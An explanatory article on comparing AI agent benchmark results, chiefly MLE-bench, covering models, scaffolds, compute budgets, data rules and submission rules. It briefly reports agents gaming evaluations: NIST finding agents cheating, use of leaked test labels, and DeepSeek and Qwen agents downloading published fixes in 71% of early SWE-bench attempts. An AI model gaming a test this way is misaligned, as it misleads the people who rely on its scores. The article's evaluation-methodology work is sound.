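# Comparing AI agents across papers: matching models, compute budgets and submission rules

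## What an agent's benchmark score measures

An AI agent is a language model placed in software that lets it act over many steps, for example by running code, reading the output and trying again. The *model*, which some sources call the backbone, is the trained network that produces the text. The *scaffold*, which many sources call the harness, is the software around the model: the prompts, tools, memory and any procedure for searching among candidate solutions. Older AI research used "agent" for anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. *AI agents that matter* points out that this definition would cover a thermostat. Language model researchers use the word more narrowly, and many treat being an agent as a matter of degree.

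A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks graded in a fixed way. Developers run an agent on the tasks and publish the result as a single number, often with a model's name attached. However, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. The score also depends on the agent's *budget*, a limit on the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), attempts, money, hours or processor time it can use on each task. Following one task from instruction to grade shows where the model, scaffold and budget each affect the score.

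### One task from instruction to grade

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given dataset. In one competition, from 2019, the task was to predict the scalar coupling constant, a measure of the magnetic interaction between two atoms in a molecule. Chemists can calculate it using quantum mechanics, but this takes days or weeks per molecule, so they want a fast estimate.

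The agent receives written instructions to read the competition's description, train a predictive model on the data provided, and write its predictions for a list of atom pairs to a file. It may not fill in the predictions by hand or look at other people's solutions. A checking tool reports whether the file's format is valid but gives no score. In the standard setup, the agent has 24 hours and a machine with one graphics processor (GPU).

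The next steps depend on the scaffold. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang et al., 2026) describes how AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle competitions, searches over whole programs. AIDE has the model draft a few programs and runs each one. When a program crashes, the model receives the error message and tries to fix it. When a program works, the model makes one change that might improve it. Each program holds back part of the training data, called the *validation set*, and measures its own accuracy on it. AIDE uses the validation scores to decide which program to improve next and, when time runs out, which program's predictions to submit.

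The grader then scores the agent's chosen program on the *test set*, which is data whose answers the agent has never seen. For the chemistry task, the grader computes the mean absolute error for each type of coupling, takes the logarithm of each and averages across the types, so a lower score is better. The program with the best validation score may not have the best test score. Chan and colleagues graded hourly snapshots of 100-hour runs and found that the number of medals sometimes fell, because AIDE doesn't always pick its best attempt. The *selection gap* is the score lost in this way.

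MLE-bench's competitions use different metrics, and an error measured on atom pairs cannot be averaged with accuracy at recognizing whales. MLE-bench therefore compares the agent with the human entrants by placing its entry on the original competition's leaderboard and applying Kaggle's medal rules. A bronze medal requires a place in the top 40% if fewer than 250 teams entered, in the top 100 if 250 to 999 did, and in the top 10% if 1,000 or more did. The benchmark's headline figure is the *medal rate*, the share of competitions in which the agent's entry would have earned at least bronze. Some papers use the *percentile rank* instead, which is the agent's simulated position among the human entrants from 0 to 100. Neither comparison with people is exact, because many of the test sets differ from the originals and agents have newer tools than the original entrants had. Kaggle often keeps its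 test answers private, so MLE-bench builds many of its test sets from the public training data.

Medal rate and percentile rank can also disagree. In a competition on identifying cacti in aerial images, 150 teams share a perfect score of 1.0, and Ko and colleagues note that an entry scoring 0.99996 sits at the 87.7th percentile but wins no medal. They also compared plain AIDE with a variant that merges several candidate programs into one. Each won medals in 11 of 51 runs, but their mean percentile ranks were 36.9 and 47.2, respectively.

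### Counting attempts

Agents rarely do equally well twice, so careful evaluators repeat the whole exercise. Each independent repetition of the same agent on the same tasks is a *seed*. The share of tasks solved in a single attempt, averaged over the seeds, is *pass@1*; *pass@k* is the share solved by at least one of k attempts. If c out of n seeds succeed on a task, the usual estimate of pass@k for that task is

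$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and the benchmark score is the average over tasks. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, all fail. A competition in which one run out of three earns a medal therefore counts as a third of a success under pass@1 and as a full success under pass@3.

*ScienceFlow* (2026) reports that its agent won a medal in at least one of three runs in 54 of the 75 competitions, or 72.0%. The paper rightly labels this figure descriptive and reports the medal rate per run separately. The rate per run is below 72.0% unless all three runs won medals in the same 54 competitions. Comparing the 72.0% with a rival's pass@1 would compare three tries with one, and extra tries can raise the score a lot. OpenAI's o1-preview model in AIDE went from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight.

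### Six conditions behind one number

The chemistry task brings in every condition that shapes an agent's score on a given benchmark:

$$\text{score} = f(\text{model, scaffold, budget, machine, data rules, submission rule})$$

Scores vary somewhat from seed to seed by chance. The *data rules* govern what the agent may see, including the internet, earlier solutions and any feedback from the test set. The *submission rule* determines which of the agent's candidates counts. Chan and colleagues reported 16.9% under the following settings.

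| Condition | Setting |
|---|---|
| Model | o1-preview |
| Scaffold | AIDE, with small modifications |
| Budget | 24 hours per competition, one attempt |
| Machine | 36 virtual processors, 440 GB of memory, one 24 GB GPU |
| Data rules | No viewing of others' solutions, no test scores during the run |
| Submission rule | The valid candidate with the best validation score |

Every published score was produced under particular values of all six conditions, whether or not the paper reports them. For example, the agent ran on a particular machine and stopped at a particular point, and a particular candidate went to the grader. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, concludes that a score can be interpreted only together with the configuration that produced it.

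Some conditions affect the score more than others. With GPT-4o, AIDE earned medals in 8.7% of competitions, while the general-purpose scaffolds OpenHands and MLAB earned them in 4.4% and 0.8%. Raising the time limit from 24 to 100 hours increased AIDE's rate with GPT-4o from 8.7% to 11.8%. A second GPU made no clear difference, and in the logs that Chan and colleagues read, the agent never tried to use it. This result comes from one 2024 agent, and later agents may respond differently to a second GPU. On the chemistry task, the agent in *AIRA_2* (2026) reached a percentile rank of 30.7 after 3 hours, 63.1 after 24 and 78.1 after 72. The intervals are wide (41 to 94 at 24 hours), but those at 3 and 72 hours do not overlap.

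The data and submission rules are easier to overlook because they rarely appear in a results table. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) let their agents make 100 attempts at each of ten MLE-bench competitions, returned a graded score after every attempt and counted the best one. Under the original rules, the agent gets no score until the end, so the two sets of results measure different things even though both come from MLE-bench. Evaluators at NIST, the US standards agency, who found agents cheating on evaluations, recommend that each benchmark have standard expectations about what agents may and may not use, partly to make results more comparable.

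### The missing run

Suppose a paper introduces a new scaffold, runs it with a new model and scores 55. The best earlier result, 40, came from an old scaffold with an old model. The paper credits its scaffold with the 15-point gain.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| **Old scaffold** | 40 | not run |
| **New scaffold** | not run | 55 |

The claim depends on the empty cell at the top right, which is the old scaffold's score with the new model. If that score is 54, the new model accounts for 14 of the 15 points and the new scaffold adds 1. If it is 42, the new scaffold adds 13. If it is 57, the new scaffold lowers the new model's score by 2. The two published scores, 40 and 55, fit all three cases, so no statistical analysis of them can attribute the gap without the missing run.

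Suppose an old model scores 40 with an old scaffold and 50 with a new one, while a new model scores 54 with the old scaffold and 55 with the new one. The new scaffold adds 10 points to the old model's score but only 1 to the new model's, so its effect has no single value. Statisticians call this an interaction. For this reason, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats testing all four combinations as the smallest valid design for dividing credit between model and scaffold, with the task order, execution environment, grading script, model settings and stopping rules all held constant.

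Tam and colleagues filled in such a grid, and their numbers look much like the invented ones. They scored agents on a scale where 0 is a do-nothing submission and 100 is the gold-medal threshold. Their plain scaffold forgets the oldest attempts when the model's context window (the text it can take in at once) fills up. The improved one keeps a short digest of every attempt and can reopen any of them in full. With the weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, the change raised the score from 70.5 to 76.1. With the stronger gpt-6-sol it raised the score from 93.2 to 94.7. Had they published only the two opposite corners, 70.5 and 94.7, a reader might have credited the better memory with 24.2 points. With the stronger model it was worth 1.5. (Some of the shrinkage may come from a lack of room, since 93.2 is already close to gold.)

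Changing the model can widen an agent's lead over its rivals, so the lead measured with one model may be a poor guide to the lead with another. *AiScientist*, the agent in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026), earned medals in 81.82% of attempts on the 22 easiest MLE-bench competitions, whether it ran Gemini-3-Flash or GLM-5. Its lead over the strongest rival running the same model was 4.55 percentage points with Gemini-3-Flash and 16.67 with GLM-5.

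Cells are usually left empty because the runs are too expensive. One pass through MLE-bench at 24 hours per competition takes 1,800 GPU-hours, and a single seed of o1-preview in AIDE used an average of 127.5 million input tokens. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026) cites this expense when it reuses its rivals' reported scores, and runs its own agent on a machine with two GPUs. *Praxist* (2026) runs all its comparisons locally on the same hardware pool and does not compare the results with the public leaderboard, whose entries follow different run conventions.

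### Three claims a comparison can make

Much of the confusion in published comparisons comes from running one kind of comparison and drawing a conclusion that requires another. To show that one model is better than another, researchers need to run both with the same scaffold, budget, machine, data rules and submission rule. Even then, the result holds only for that scaffold. Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 software-repair tasks. GPT-5.4 came first in the simplest scaffold, Kimi K2.6 in the middle one and GLM-5.1 in the most elaborate. The leads were between 0.5 and 2.5 points over two runs, so chance could explain some of the changes in ranking, but a reader who saw results from only one scaffold would have reached a different conclusion about the best model depending on which scaffold it was.

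Zhang and colleagues found that scores varied far more across scaffolds than across models. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) found the reverse. They ran five models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each, and attributed 58% of the variation in scores to the model, 12% to the scaffold, 12% to the interaction between them and 18% to reruns. The choice of models probably explains much of the disagreement, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately picked three that were close together on a coding leaderboard, which left little room for differences between models. There is no general answer to whether the model or the scaffold matters more, so there is no standard correction for a mismatched pair of scores.

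Showing that one scaffold is better than another requires running both with the same model and under the same other conditions. Wang and colleagues held fixed the exact version of each model, the software that served it, its context window, the deadline and the seeds. They left each scaffold's own prompts, retry rules and stopping rules unchanged, since those are part of the scaffold being tested.

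The easiest claim to support is that one complete system is better than another, because the model and the scaffold may both differ and their effects don't have to be separated. Zhang and colleagues regard a single score as well-defined only as a property of the whole agent. The tasks, the grader and the data rules still have to match. Budgets should match too, or at least appear beside the scores, because a system that wins by spending ten times as much may not be the better one to buy.

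A researcher deciding whether to adopt a new search procedure needs the claim about scaffolds, and one deciding which model to build on needs the claim about models. Buyers mostly need the claim about complete systems, at a price they would pay. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from January 2026, includes procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the users of evaluation reports.

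Organisations that assess risk also rely on these scores. Chan and colleagues suggest MLE-bench as a measure of autonomy under the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For that purpose, the relevant system is the strongest one somebody could build around the model, so a low score with a plain scaffold offers little reassurance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, similarly says that a standard scaffold is usually enough for comparing models, but that assessing the frontier of capability requires the leading agent products.

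## Checking whether published scores can be compared

A reader can list the six conditions for each row of a results table and see which differ, which makes it possible to judge a comparison without running any agents. The MLE-bench leaderboard is a useful example because many papers copy scores from it. Chan and colleagues maintain it in the benchmark's public code repository. Entrants run their agents on their own machines, grade the results with the official tool and submit the grading reports.

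The board has changed little since the spring of 2026. A copy from February has 26 rows, and an agent named Disarray has the top score, 77.78%. The maintainers later moved Disarray and another entry, LoongFlow, to a separate table for runs with *test-set feedback*, meaning that information about hidden test scores reaches the agent or its search procedure during a run. In April they paused new submissions, which the entrant warlockee (2026) acknowledges in *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)*. *ScienceFlow*, from August, reproduces a main table of 28 rows with a top score of 64.44%. Chan and colleagues plan a second version of the benchmark, with repaired tasks and a column that separates old results from new ones. This version had apparently not appeared by August, when the ScienceFlow team still used the old board and made one of the pending repairs themselves.

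### What the columns record

Chan and colleagues recommend a standard setup for comparing scores. They treat its running time and machine only as defaults and ask entrants who use different ones to report them.

| Condition | Recommended | What entrants used |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Any | Single models, mixtures of up to four, one undisclosed |
| Running time | 24 hours | 12, 24 or 36 hours |
| Machine | 36 virtual processors, 440 GB of memory, one 24 GB A10 GPU | From one V100 GPU to two H100s |
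| Seeds | At least 3 | Some rows count missing runs as failures |
| Outside knowledge | No viewing of others' solutions | Web search, a prepared knowledge base, or neither |

The model column doesn't always identify one model. Disarray combined four models from three companies. PiEvolve and Leeroo are listed under Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, but according to a footnote, some of their modules use GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Neo's model is listed as "undisclosed". The records are worse on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues from GitHub. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found a single usable model tag on only 61 of 134 submissions. Some entrants wrote claude-sonnet-4 and others claude-4-sonnet for the same model, and some gave a web address instead of a name.

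The next four columns give the medal rate for the 22 low-complexity competitions (a subset called Lite), the 38 of medium complexity, the 15 of high complexity, and all 75 together. Some papers report only the Lite score because Lite takes much less compute to run. However, it no longer separates the leading agents. Six entries in *ScienceFlow*'s comparison have the same Lite score, 80.30% (53 medals in 66 runs), but their scores on all 75 competitions range from 61.33% to 70.22%.

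Two Lite scores may not cover the same competitions. warlockee reports medals in 20 of 22 competitions, or 90.91%, from a single seed. Its list replaces the official taxi fare competition, in which the agent won no medal, with Spaceship Titanic, in which it won gold. On the official list the score would be 19 of 22, or 86.4%. (warlockee blames the missing taxi medal on a fault in the grader.) *DataMaster* (2026) uses the official 22 competitions but changes the task. Its agent starts with a working solution and may change only the data, not the model architecture or training script, so its score shouldn't be compared directly with those of agents that started with nothing.

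The leaderboard has a column for running time but none for hardware. In the February copy, 19 entries ran for 24 hours, six for 12 and one for 36. Participants discussing BenMyoung's entry, in *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results*, refer to a table that one of them posted as issue 138 in the benchmark's repository. That participant used papers, code and submission notes to fill in the missing conditions for every entry, and invited corrections. According to the table, the machines range from 12 virtual processors with one V100 GPU (released in 2017) to 48 with two H100s (2022). Only seven of the 28 entries on the main board used the recommended single A10, and six of those are the original 2024 baselines.

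Hardware can also vary within a row. *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)* (hundredwz, 2026) lists two A10s or two H20s, depending on which machine a run used. BenMyoung lists an A100 with 80 GB of memory and an RTX 4060 with 16 GB.

The board has no column for outside knowledge either. According to the participant who opened issue 138, some agents search the web during a run, some start with a prepared store of advice about models and methods, and others do neither. Such a store may raise scores considerably. ML-Master 2.0, the agent in *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science*, built one from 407 Kaggle competitions outside MLE-bench. It won medals in 72.7% of Lite competitions with the store and 54.5% without it. The difference is four medals, based on one run of each version, so chance may account for part of it.

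Short descriptions of the data rules can mislead. BenMyoung's team described its sandbox as having "no network access", although the agent downloaded pretrained models while it worked. When another participant asked, the team said it had meant no web search and changed the wording.

Another column marks known leakage, where faults in the tasks let hidden answers reach the agent. Since April 2025, the maintainers have marked it when entrants state that their agent uses leaked test labels, so an empty cell means only that nobody declared any. Chan and colleagues list known problems in 11 competitions and have postponed the repairs to avoid invalidating existing scores. In four of the 11, files given to the agent reveal test answers or make a near-perfect score trivial. Three others have leaderboards so crowded that the top score barely differs from the median. The chemistry competition described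 earlier is also on the list, because one of its data files lacks the test molecules. Leaks in the four competitions could add at most 5.3 percentage points to an agent's medal rate, which is more than the gap between many neighbouring rows. The actual gain may be smaller, because an agent has to find a leak to benefit and might have earned the medal anyway.

The last two columns show whether the code and grading reports are public. Every row in the February copy has grading reports, which let a reader check the medals for each competition, but only 14 of the 26 have source code. A maintainer confirmed in the discussion of LoongFlow that entrants don't have to provide code or a full description of their method. For the other 12 rows, readers depend largely on the entrants' account of what the agent could see and how it chose its submission.

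### Finding informative pairs of rows

In a *matched comparison*, the systems differ only in the thing under study. Sorting the board by agent and then by model reveals some pairs that come close to this, although the board wasn't designed to provide matched comparisons.

| Same | Different | Medal rates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE, 24 hours | GPT-4o; o1-preview | 8.6; 17.1 |
| GPT-4o, 24 hours | MLAB; OpenHands; AIDE | 1.6; 4.9; 8.6 |
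| DeepSeek-R1, 12 hours | ML-Master; InternAgent | 29.3; 36.4 |
| PiEvolve, same mix of models | 12 hours; 24 hours | 52.0; 61.3 |
| R&D-Agent | o1-preview, 24 hours; GPT-5, 12 hours | 22.4; 35.1 |

The first two lines give the fairest comparisons, because Chan and colleagues ran all of these agents themselves on the recommended machine. With AIDE as the scaffold, the newer model doubled the medal rate. But the 24-hour limit doesn't fix the number of tokens, so one model or scaffold may have used far more than another. The results also date from 2024, and the gaps may be a different size with current models. The board's figures differ slightly from those in the original paper. MLAB has 1.6% on the board and 0.8% in the paper, so it matters which figure a later author copied.

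The two agents using DeepSeek-R1 both ran for 12 hours and, according to issue 138, on closely related GPUs, so InternAgent's 7-point lead is better evidence about scaffolds than most gaps on the leaderboard. However, ML-Master's machine had more than twice as much memory, and each agent used its own outside knowledge.

The gap between PiEvolve's two scores may not come only from the 12 extra hours, even though the two rows have the same date and differ only in hours. According to a footnote, both scores count missing runs as failures, and the board doesn't show how many were missing from each. If more of the 12-hour runs were missing, the gap would widen even if the agent gained nothing from the extra time.

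R&D-Agent improved by almost 13 points with a newer model and half the time limit. If extra time doesn't hurt the agent's score, the shorter limit can't explain the improvement. The newer model probably explains much of it, but the rows are four months apart and the agent's code may have changed in between.

Comparing pairs of runs that share a model or scaffold can roughly divide a larger gap. AIDE with o1-preview scored 17.1% and R&D-Agent with GPT-5 scored 35.1%, a difference of 18 points. The leaderboard also lists R&D-Agent with o1-preview at 22.4%. The two scaffolds therefore differ by 5.3 points with o1-preview, and the two models differ by 12.7 points with R&D-Agent. There is no run of AIDE with GPT-5, which might have divided the gap differently. The hardware also differed, with AIDE using three times as many virtual processors and a different GPU.

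### Why papers borrow their baselines

A *borrowed baseline* is a rival agent's score that an author copies from a paper or leaderboard instead of rerunning the agent under the new conditions. Authors borrow scores mainly because reruns take so much compute. One pass through MLE-bench takes 1,800 GPU-hours, so testing one agent with three seeds takes 5,400, or 10,800 on a machine with two GPUs. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) say this is why faithful reruns are rare and why published MLE-bench results almost always come from different models and hardware. They reran rival agents on 30 of MLE-bench's 75 competitions.

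Model fees add to the cost. *Praxist* reports US$38,370 in model costs for running its baseline, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, on all 75 competitions. If an agent's code is private, other researchers can't rerun it whatever their budget.

The ML-Master 2.0 paper takes its baselines from the leaderboard because of the cost. It reports that the agent's 56.44% is a 92.7% relative improvement over its predecessor, ML-Master, and credits the agent's ability to accumulate and reuse experience. But ML-Master used DeepSeek-R1 for 12 hours and, according to issue 138, had one A100. ML-Master 2.0 used DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale for 24 hours with two RTX 4090s. The 27-point gap includes the effects of all these changes. The paper's test with and without the stored knowledge is better evidence for its explanation, even with only one run of each version, because it changed one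 part of the same agent.

Other benchmarks share this problem with MLE-bench. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) looked for earlier results on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. Only two had been run with the same scaffold on four or more of the models in their study. For the other seven, a reader comparing the models would have had to combine scores from different scaffolds.

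### Auditing one headline margin

*ScienceFlow* reports a medal rate of 70.22% on all 75 competitions, 4.92 points above the best earlier result it found, which was 65.30% for MLEvolve with Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview. The paper discloses how the two differ, so readers can audit the comparison.

ScienceFlow used a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview, and had 24 hours per competition, while MLEvolve had 12. It also had up to two GPUs. Its developers estimate that it would have scored 63.56% with at most one, which is below MLEvolve's score. That estimate is probably too low, because it counts every medal from a two-GPU run as lost, and the agent might have won some of them with one GPU. The ScienceFlow team also used a repaired version of a speech-recognition competition, which is worth 1.33 points, while the borrowed scores come from whatever version their authors ran.

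None of this shows that ScienceFlow is the weaker system. It earned more medals under the conditions its developers chose, with a different and possibly cheaper model. But the 4.92-point difference can't be attributed to its method of saving and restoring earlier work, which is what the paper proposes. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the developers removed parts of their agent and ran each version three times on Lite. The full agent won medals in 80.30% of runs, compared with 66.67% without the mechanism that decides when to return to an earlier state and 69.70% without the one that manages computing jobs.

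### Questions to put to a results table

The order below puts first the questions that can rule out a comparison fastest.

1. Is the claim about a model, a scaffold or a complete system? The answer determines which of the remaining conditions have to match.
2. Did every system face the same tasks? Check the list of competitions as well as the benchmark's name, and look for repaired versions, substitutions and starting code.
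3. Is every score a medal rate per run, or are some the best of several runs? *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026) reports, for each Lite competition, the best medal recorded in a whole campaign, and some of its "confirmation" runs only resubmit an existing prediction file.
4. Who ran the baselines? If the authors copied them, go to the original source for the conditions and the date.
5. Which exact models did each system use, including helpers for planning, summarising or choosing among solutions?
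6. Is a scaffold with the same name also the same version, and did its developers tune it for this benchmark?
7. How many hours, tokens, attempts and dollars could each system spend on a task? Equal hours don't imply equal amounts of the others.
8. What machine did each run have to itself? In *DataMaster*, four competitions share one GPU, so the number of GPUs in the server would give the wrong impression.
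9. What could the agent see? Ask separately about web search, stored knowledge, downloaded models and test scores, and whether anyone outside the team could check the answers.
10. Who or what chose the final submission, and using which data?
11. How many seeds are behind each score, and how did the authors treat missing runs? Brilliantov and colleagues note that MLE-bench papers rarely use more than three seeds and that their headline margins can be smaller than the spread between runs.
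12. Does the same paper or leaderboard contain a closer pair? An experiment that removes one part of an agent, or a row with the same model and hours, often supports a narrower claim with fewer assumptions.

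## Comparing scaffolds with the model held fixed

Several research groups compared scaffolds in 2026 while holding the model fixed, and their results seem to conflict. In some experiments, swapping the scaffold changed the results no more than rerunning the same agent did, but in others it changed the score by 20 points or more.

### What "the same model" has to mean

Two scaffolds run the same model only if every call they make, including helper calls, goes to the same dated release, at the same numerical precision, through a provider or server that handles both scaffolds' requests correctly. For each call, the reasoning effort (a setting for how much the model writes to itself before it answers), context window and response length limit should also match, or the authors should explain why they differ.

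The release matters because one product name can cover several releases that behave differently. Brilliantov and colleagues tested preview and final releases of DeepSeek V4. The previews did about equally well whether the model could run code itself or could only reply with text, while the final releases did clearly better when they could run code. An experimenter could therefore reach different conclusions about whether a scaffold should let the model run code, depending on the release. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) call release 0731 simply DeepSeek V4 Flash, but Brilliantov and colleagues list 0731 as the preview. One of the labels may be a mistake, but as printed, the same name refers to different releases in the two papers.

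Many groups run compressed copies of large models, and compression can change a model's output. Brilliantov and colleagues used a version of GLM 5.2 that Nvidia had compressed to four-bit precision, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with scores from the original weights.

The software that serves the model can also break one scaffold and leave another unaffected. MLEvolve requires the model to answer some calls by using a particular tool. On the server that Brilliantov and colleagues used, this requirement did not allow for the reasoning that GLM 5.2 writes first, and every such call failed. The same server rejected some of ScienceFlow's requests because they included an empty list of tools. The team fixed both bugs before the main runs, because otherwise the two scaffolds would have looked much worse than they are.

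Using the same settings for every scaffold doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In a test on ten competitions, MLEvolve with DeepSeek V4 Flash won no medals at maximum reasoning effort but won them in 25% of runs at medium effort. MLEvolve makes many short, separate calls, so long reasoning slows down its search. At maximum effort, the model wrote a median of 37,124 characters of reasoning per call, and MLEvolve got through 18.5 candidate programs in 24 hours. At medium effort, the figures were 7,069 characters and 62.8 programs. Brilliantov and colleagues therefore used medium effort for this pairing and maximum effort everywhere else. Giving each scaffold its best setting is a reasonable alternative to using the same one for all, provided that each gets a similar amount of tuning.

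The size of the context window depends on the model and how it is served, but the scaffold determines what happens when the window fills up. Liu and Han served two Qwen models with a window of 131,000 tokens. When the conversation reaches about 78,000 tokens, two of their scaffolds, Claude Code and OpenCode (an open-source coding agent), summarise the older part of it. The third, mini-SWE-agent, continues until the window overflows, which ends the attempt. Liu and Han kept this difference because it is part of what they were comparing.

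A scaffold's helper calls to a model are easy to miss. MLEvolve uses a model to find the validation score in each program's output, and ScienceFlow can use one to decide when a worker may start another GPU job. If one scaffold sends such calls to a stronger model, the comparison no longer isolates the scaffold. A second model may also have been used to develop the scaffold before the test. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) includes a scaffold called Meta-Harness, which a DeepSeek model produced by repeatedly rewriting a simpler one.

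### From a chat interface to a coding environment

Brilliantov and colleagues at EPFL and Apple studied which parts of a scaffold still help a strong model. They rebuilt the common parts in a single codebase on top of OpenCode and tested them one at a time. Most tests used GLM 5.2 on 29 MLE-bench competitions, with one A100 GPU per run.

The simplest version used a chat interface. The scaffold sent the model the task description and a summary of the data files, and the model replied with a complete program. The scaffold ran the program and, if it crashed, sent back the error and asked for a corrected version. The model couldn't open a file or test a line of code before writing the full program. Many scaffolds for machine-learning competitions, including AIDE, were built around this kind of call.

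The next version put the model in a coding environment, where it started in a folder containing the data and could read and edit files, run commands and look at the output before deciding what to do next. Both versions had up to six hours to produce one submission, and neither saw any test scores. Moving to a coding environment had the largest effect in the study. GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 improved greatly, and even Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model, did better.

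The team then extended the time to 24 hours and linked several coding sessions under four search rules. One rule always continued from the latest solution, and another from the best so far. A third balanced promising solutions against less explored ones, and the last started over each time and kept the best result. None of the rules was significantly better than another. The largest average difference was 2.7 percentile points, and its interval included zero.

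Malena, the team's own agent, is a single coding session that lasts the whole 24 hours, with no outer search. Whenever the model stops, the scaffold prompts it to continue and includes the time left. The model also has tools for registering submissions, checking the hardware and the clock, and running jobs in the background. Malena won medals in 59.4% of runs on the 29 competitions, 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points more than the versions with search rules.

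The team's records of the runs suggest why a plain session does well. In a competition on identifying individual whales, Malena settled on a two-stage design within the first 17 of 80 saved versions of its code. The other 63 versions improved parts of that design, for example by swapping the image model or raising the resolution. The model was running its own search, and it could reuse the code and trained models it already had.

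Small changes to this plain scaffold still had large effects, mostly for the worse. Adding four scheduled messages about the elapsed time cut the medal rate from 59.4% to 48.9%. Removing the hardware and clock tool together with the job tools cut it to 50.6%. Removing only the job tools did not lower the rate, so the drop probably came from the model lacking information about time and hardware. On 14 harder competitions, Malena won medals in 55.7% of runs, compared with 33.3% when three copies worked in parallel on one machine and sent each other messages. No addition to Malena produced a significant gain, but a poor one could lower a strong model's medal rate by 10 or 20 percentage points.

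### Malena against four published scaffolds

These experiments used simplified versions of each component, and a published scaffold might do better than its parts suggest, so the team also ran Malena against four complete scaffolds. MLEvolve searches a tree of whole programs, each written in a single call. In Arbor, a coordinating agent keeps a tree of ideas and passes them to other agents to test. AiScientist runs as one long conversation, saves its progress in files and can call subagents. ScienceFlow can run several workers in parallel.

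All five agents ran for 24 hours on the same type of machine, with the same copies of each model. The 30 competitions were harder on average than those in papers that report only Lite, since 25 come from outside that subset. The team repaired four competitions with known faults, including the chemistry task with the missing molecules, and ran each agent with three or four seeds. The table gives the medal rates in percent.

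| Model | Malena | Arbor | AiScientist | MLEvolve | ScienceFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 52.2 | 50.0 | not run |
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5 | 45.8 | 47.1 | 39.2 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4 | 50.0 | 45.6 | 26.7 | 34.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8 | not run | 20.0 | 22.2 | not run |

In the paper's headline comparison, which uses GLM 5.2, Malena won medals in 62.5% of runs and AiScientist, the best of the other four scaffolds, in 47.1%. The 95% interval for the difference is 8.7 to 21.9 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Malena's token costs were about six times as high. With Kimi K3, Malena and Arbor tied on medals, although Malena's mean percentile rank was 4.3 points higher. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, Arbor had the highest medal rate, but its lead over Malena could be due to chance.

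Gemma 4 31B, the weakest model, is the exception. With it, MLEvolve reached a mean percentile rank of 42.9 and Malena reached 32.4, and the interval for the difference excludes zero. The medal rates were too close to tell apart. A fixed search procedure seems to have helped a model that was less able to organise a day's work by itself.

Brilliantov and colleagues conclude that elaborate scaffolds offer no advantage over a plain coding session when the model is strong. Their results support this, because none of the four elaborate scaffolds was clearly ahead of Malena with any of the three stronger models. The choice of scaffold can still matter. With GLM 5.2, the medal rate ranged from 24.4% to 62.5% depending on the scaffold, one of the widest spreads in any of these studies. The size of Malena's lead also depends on the model. Malena was 16.7 points ahead of Arbor when both used GLM 5.2,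 but the two were level when both used Kimi K3.

The team repeated part of the comparison on 40 tasks from NatureBench, in which agents try to beat results published in Nature-family journals. Malena succeeded on 21.7% of tasks with GLM 5.2 and 26.7% with Kimi K3. AiScientist succeeded on 17.5% and 27.1%, and MLEvolve on 10.8% and 11.7%. On this benchmark, an agent can check its test score any number of times, and its best score counts. MLEvolve checked its score about half as often as the other two, so it may have done worse partly because it had fewer scored attempts.

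The authors acknowledge that they may have tuned Malena more carefully than the scaffolds they compared it with. To reduce this problem, they fixed bugs in the other scaffolds and tried alternative settings. Running ScienceFlow with one worker instead of two made no clear difference, and neither did tripling Arbor's time limit for each experiment. Changing MLEvolve's reasoning effort was the only settings change that reliably helped.

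Some unequal tuning probably remains. The team developed Malena mainly with GLM 5.2, on 29 of the 30 competitions in the final comparison, and Malena also had its largest lead with that model. However, the team didn't choose the final version by score alone, since Malena without the job tools had scored slightly higher (62.1%) in the earlier tests.

In this study, ScienceFlow scored 34.4% with DeepSeek V4 Flash, about half the rate its developers reported with a preview release of the model. The harder competitions and the single GPU may explain much of the drop, but the study can't rule out that ScienceFlow works less well outside its developers' setup.

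### Three production scaffolds and an unchanged rerun

A score difference between two scaffolds means little unless we know how much the score varies when the same model is rerun in the same scaffold. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. To measure this variation, they also reran every model in at least one unchanged scaffold. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and four also attempted 447 others. The agents had no web access because, in early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the published fix in 71% of their attempts.

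On the 45 hard tasks, swapping the scaffold switched a median of 13% of tasks between pass and fail, the same share as rerunning the same model in the same scaffold. Swapping the model switched 26%. New failures were mostly offset by new passes.

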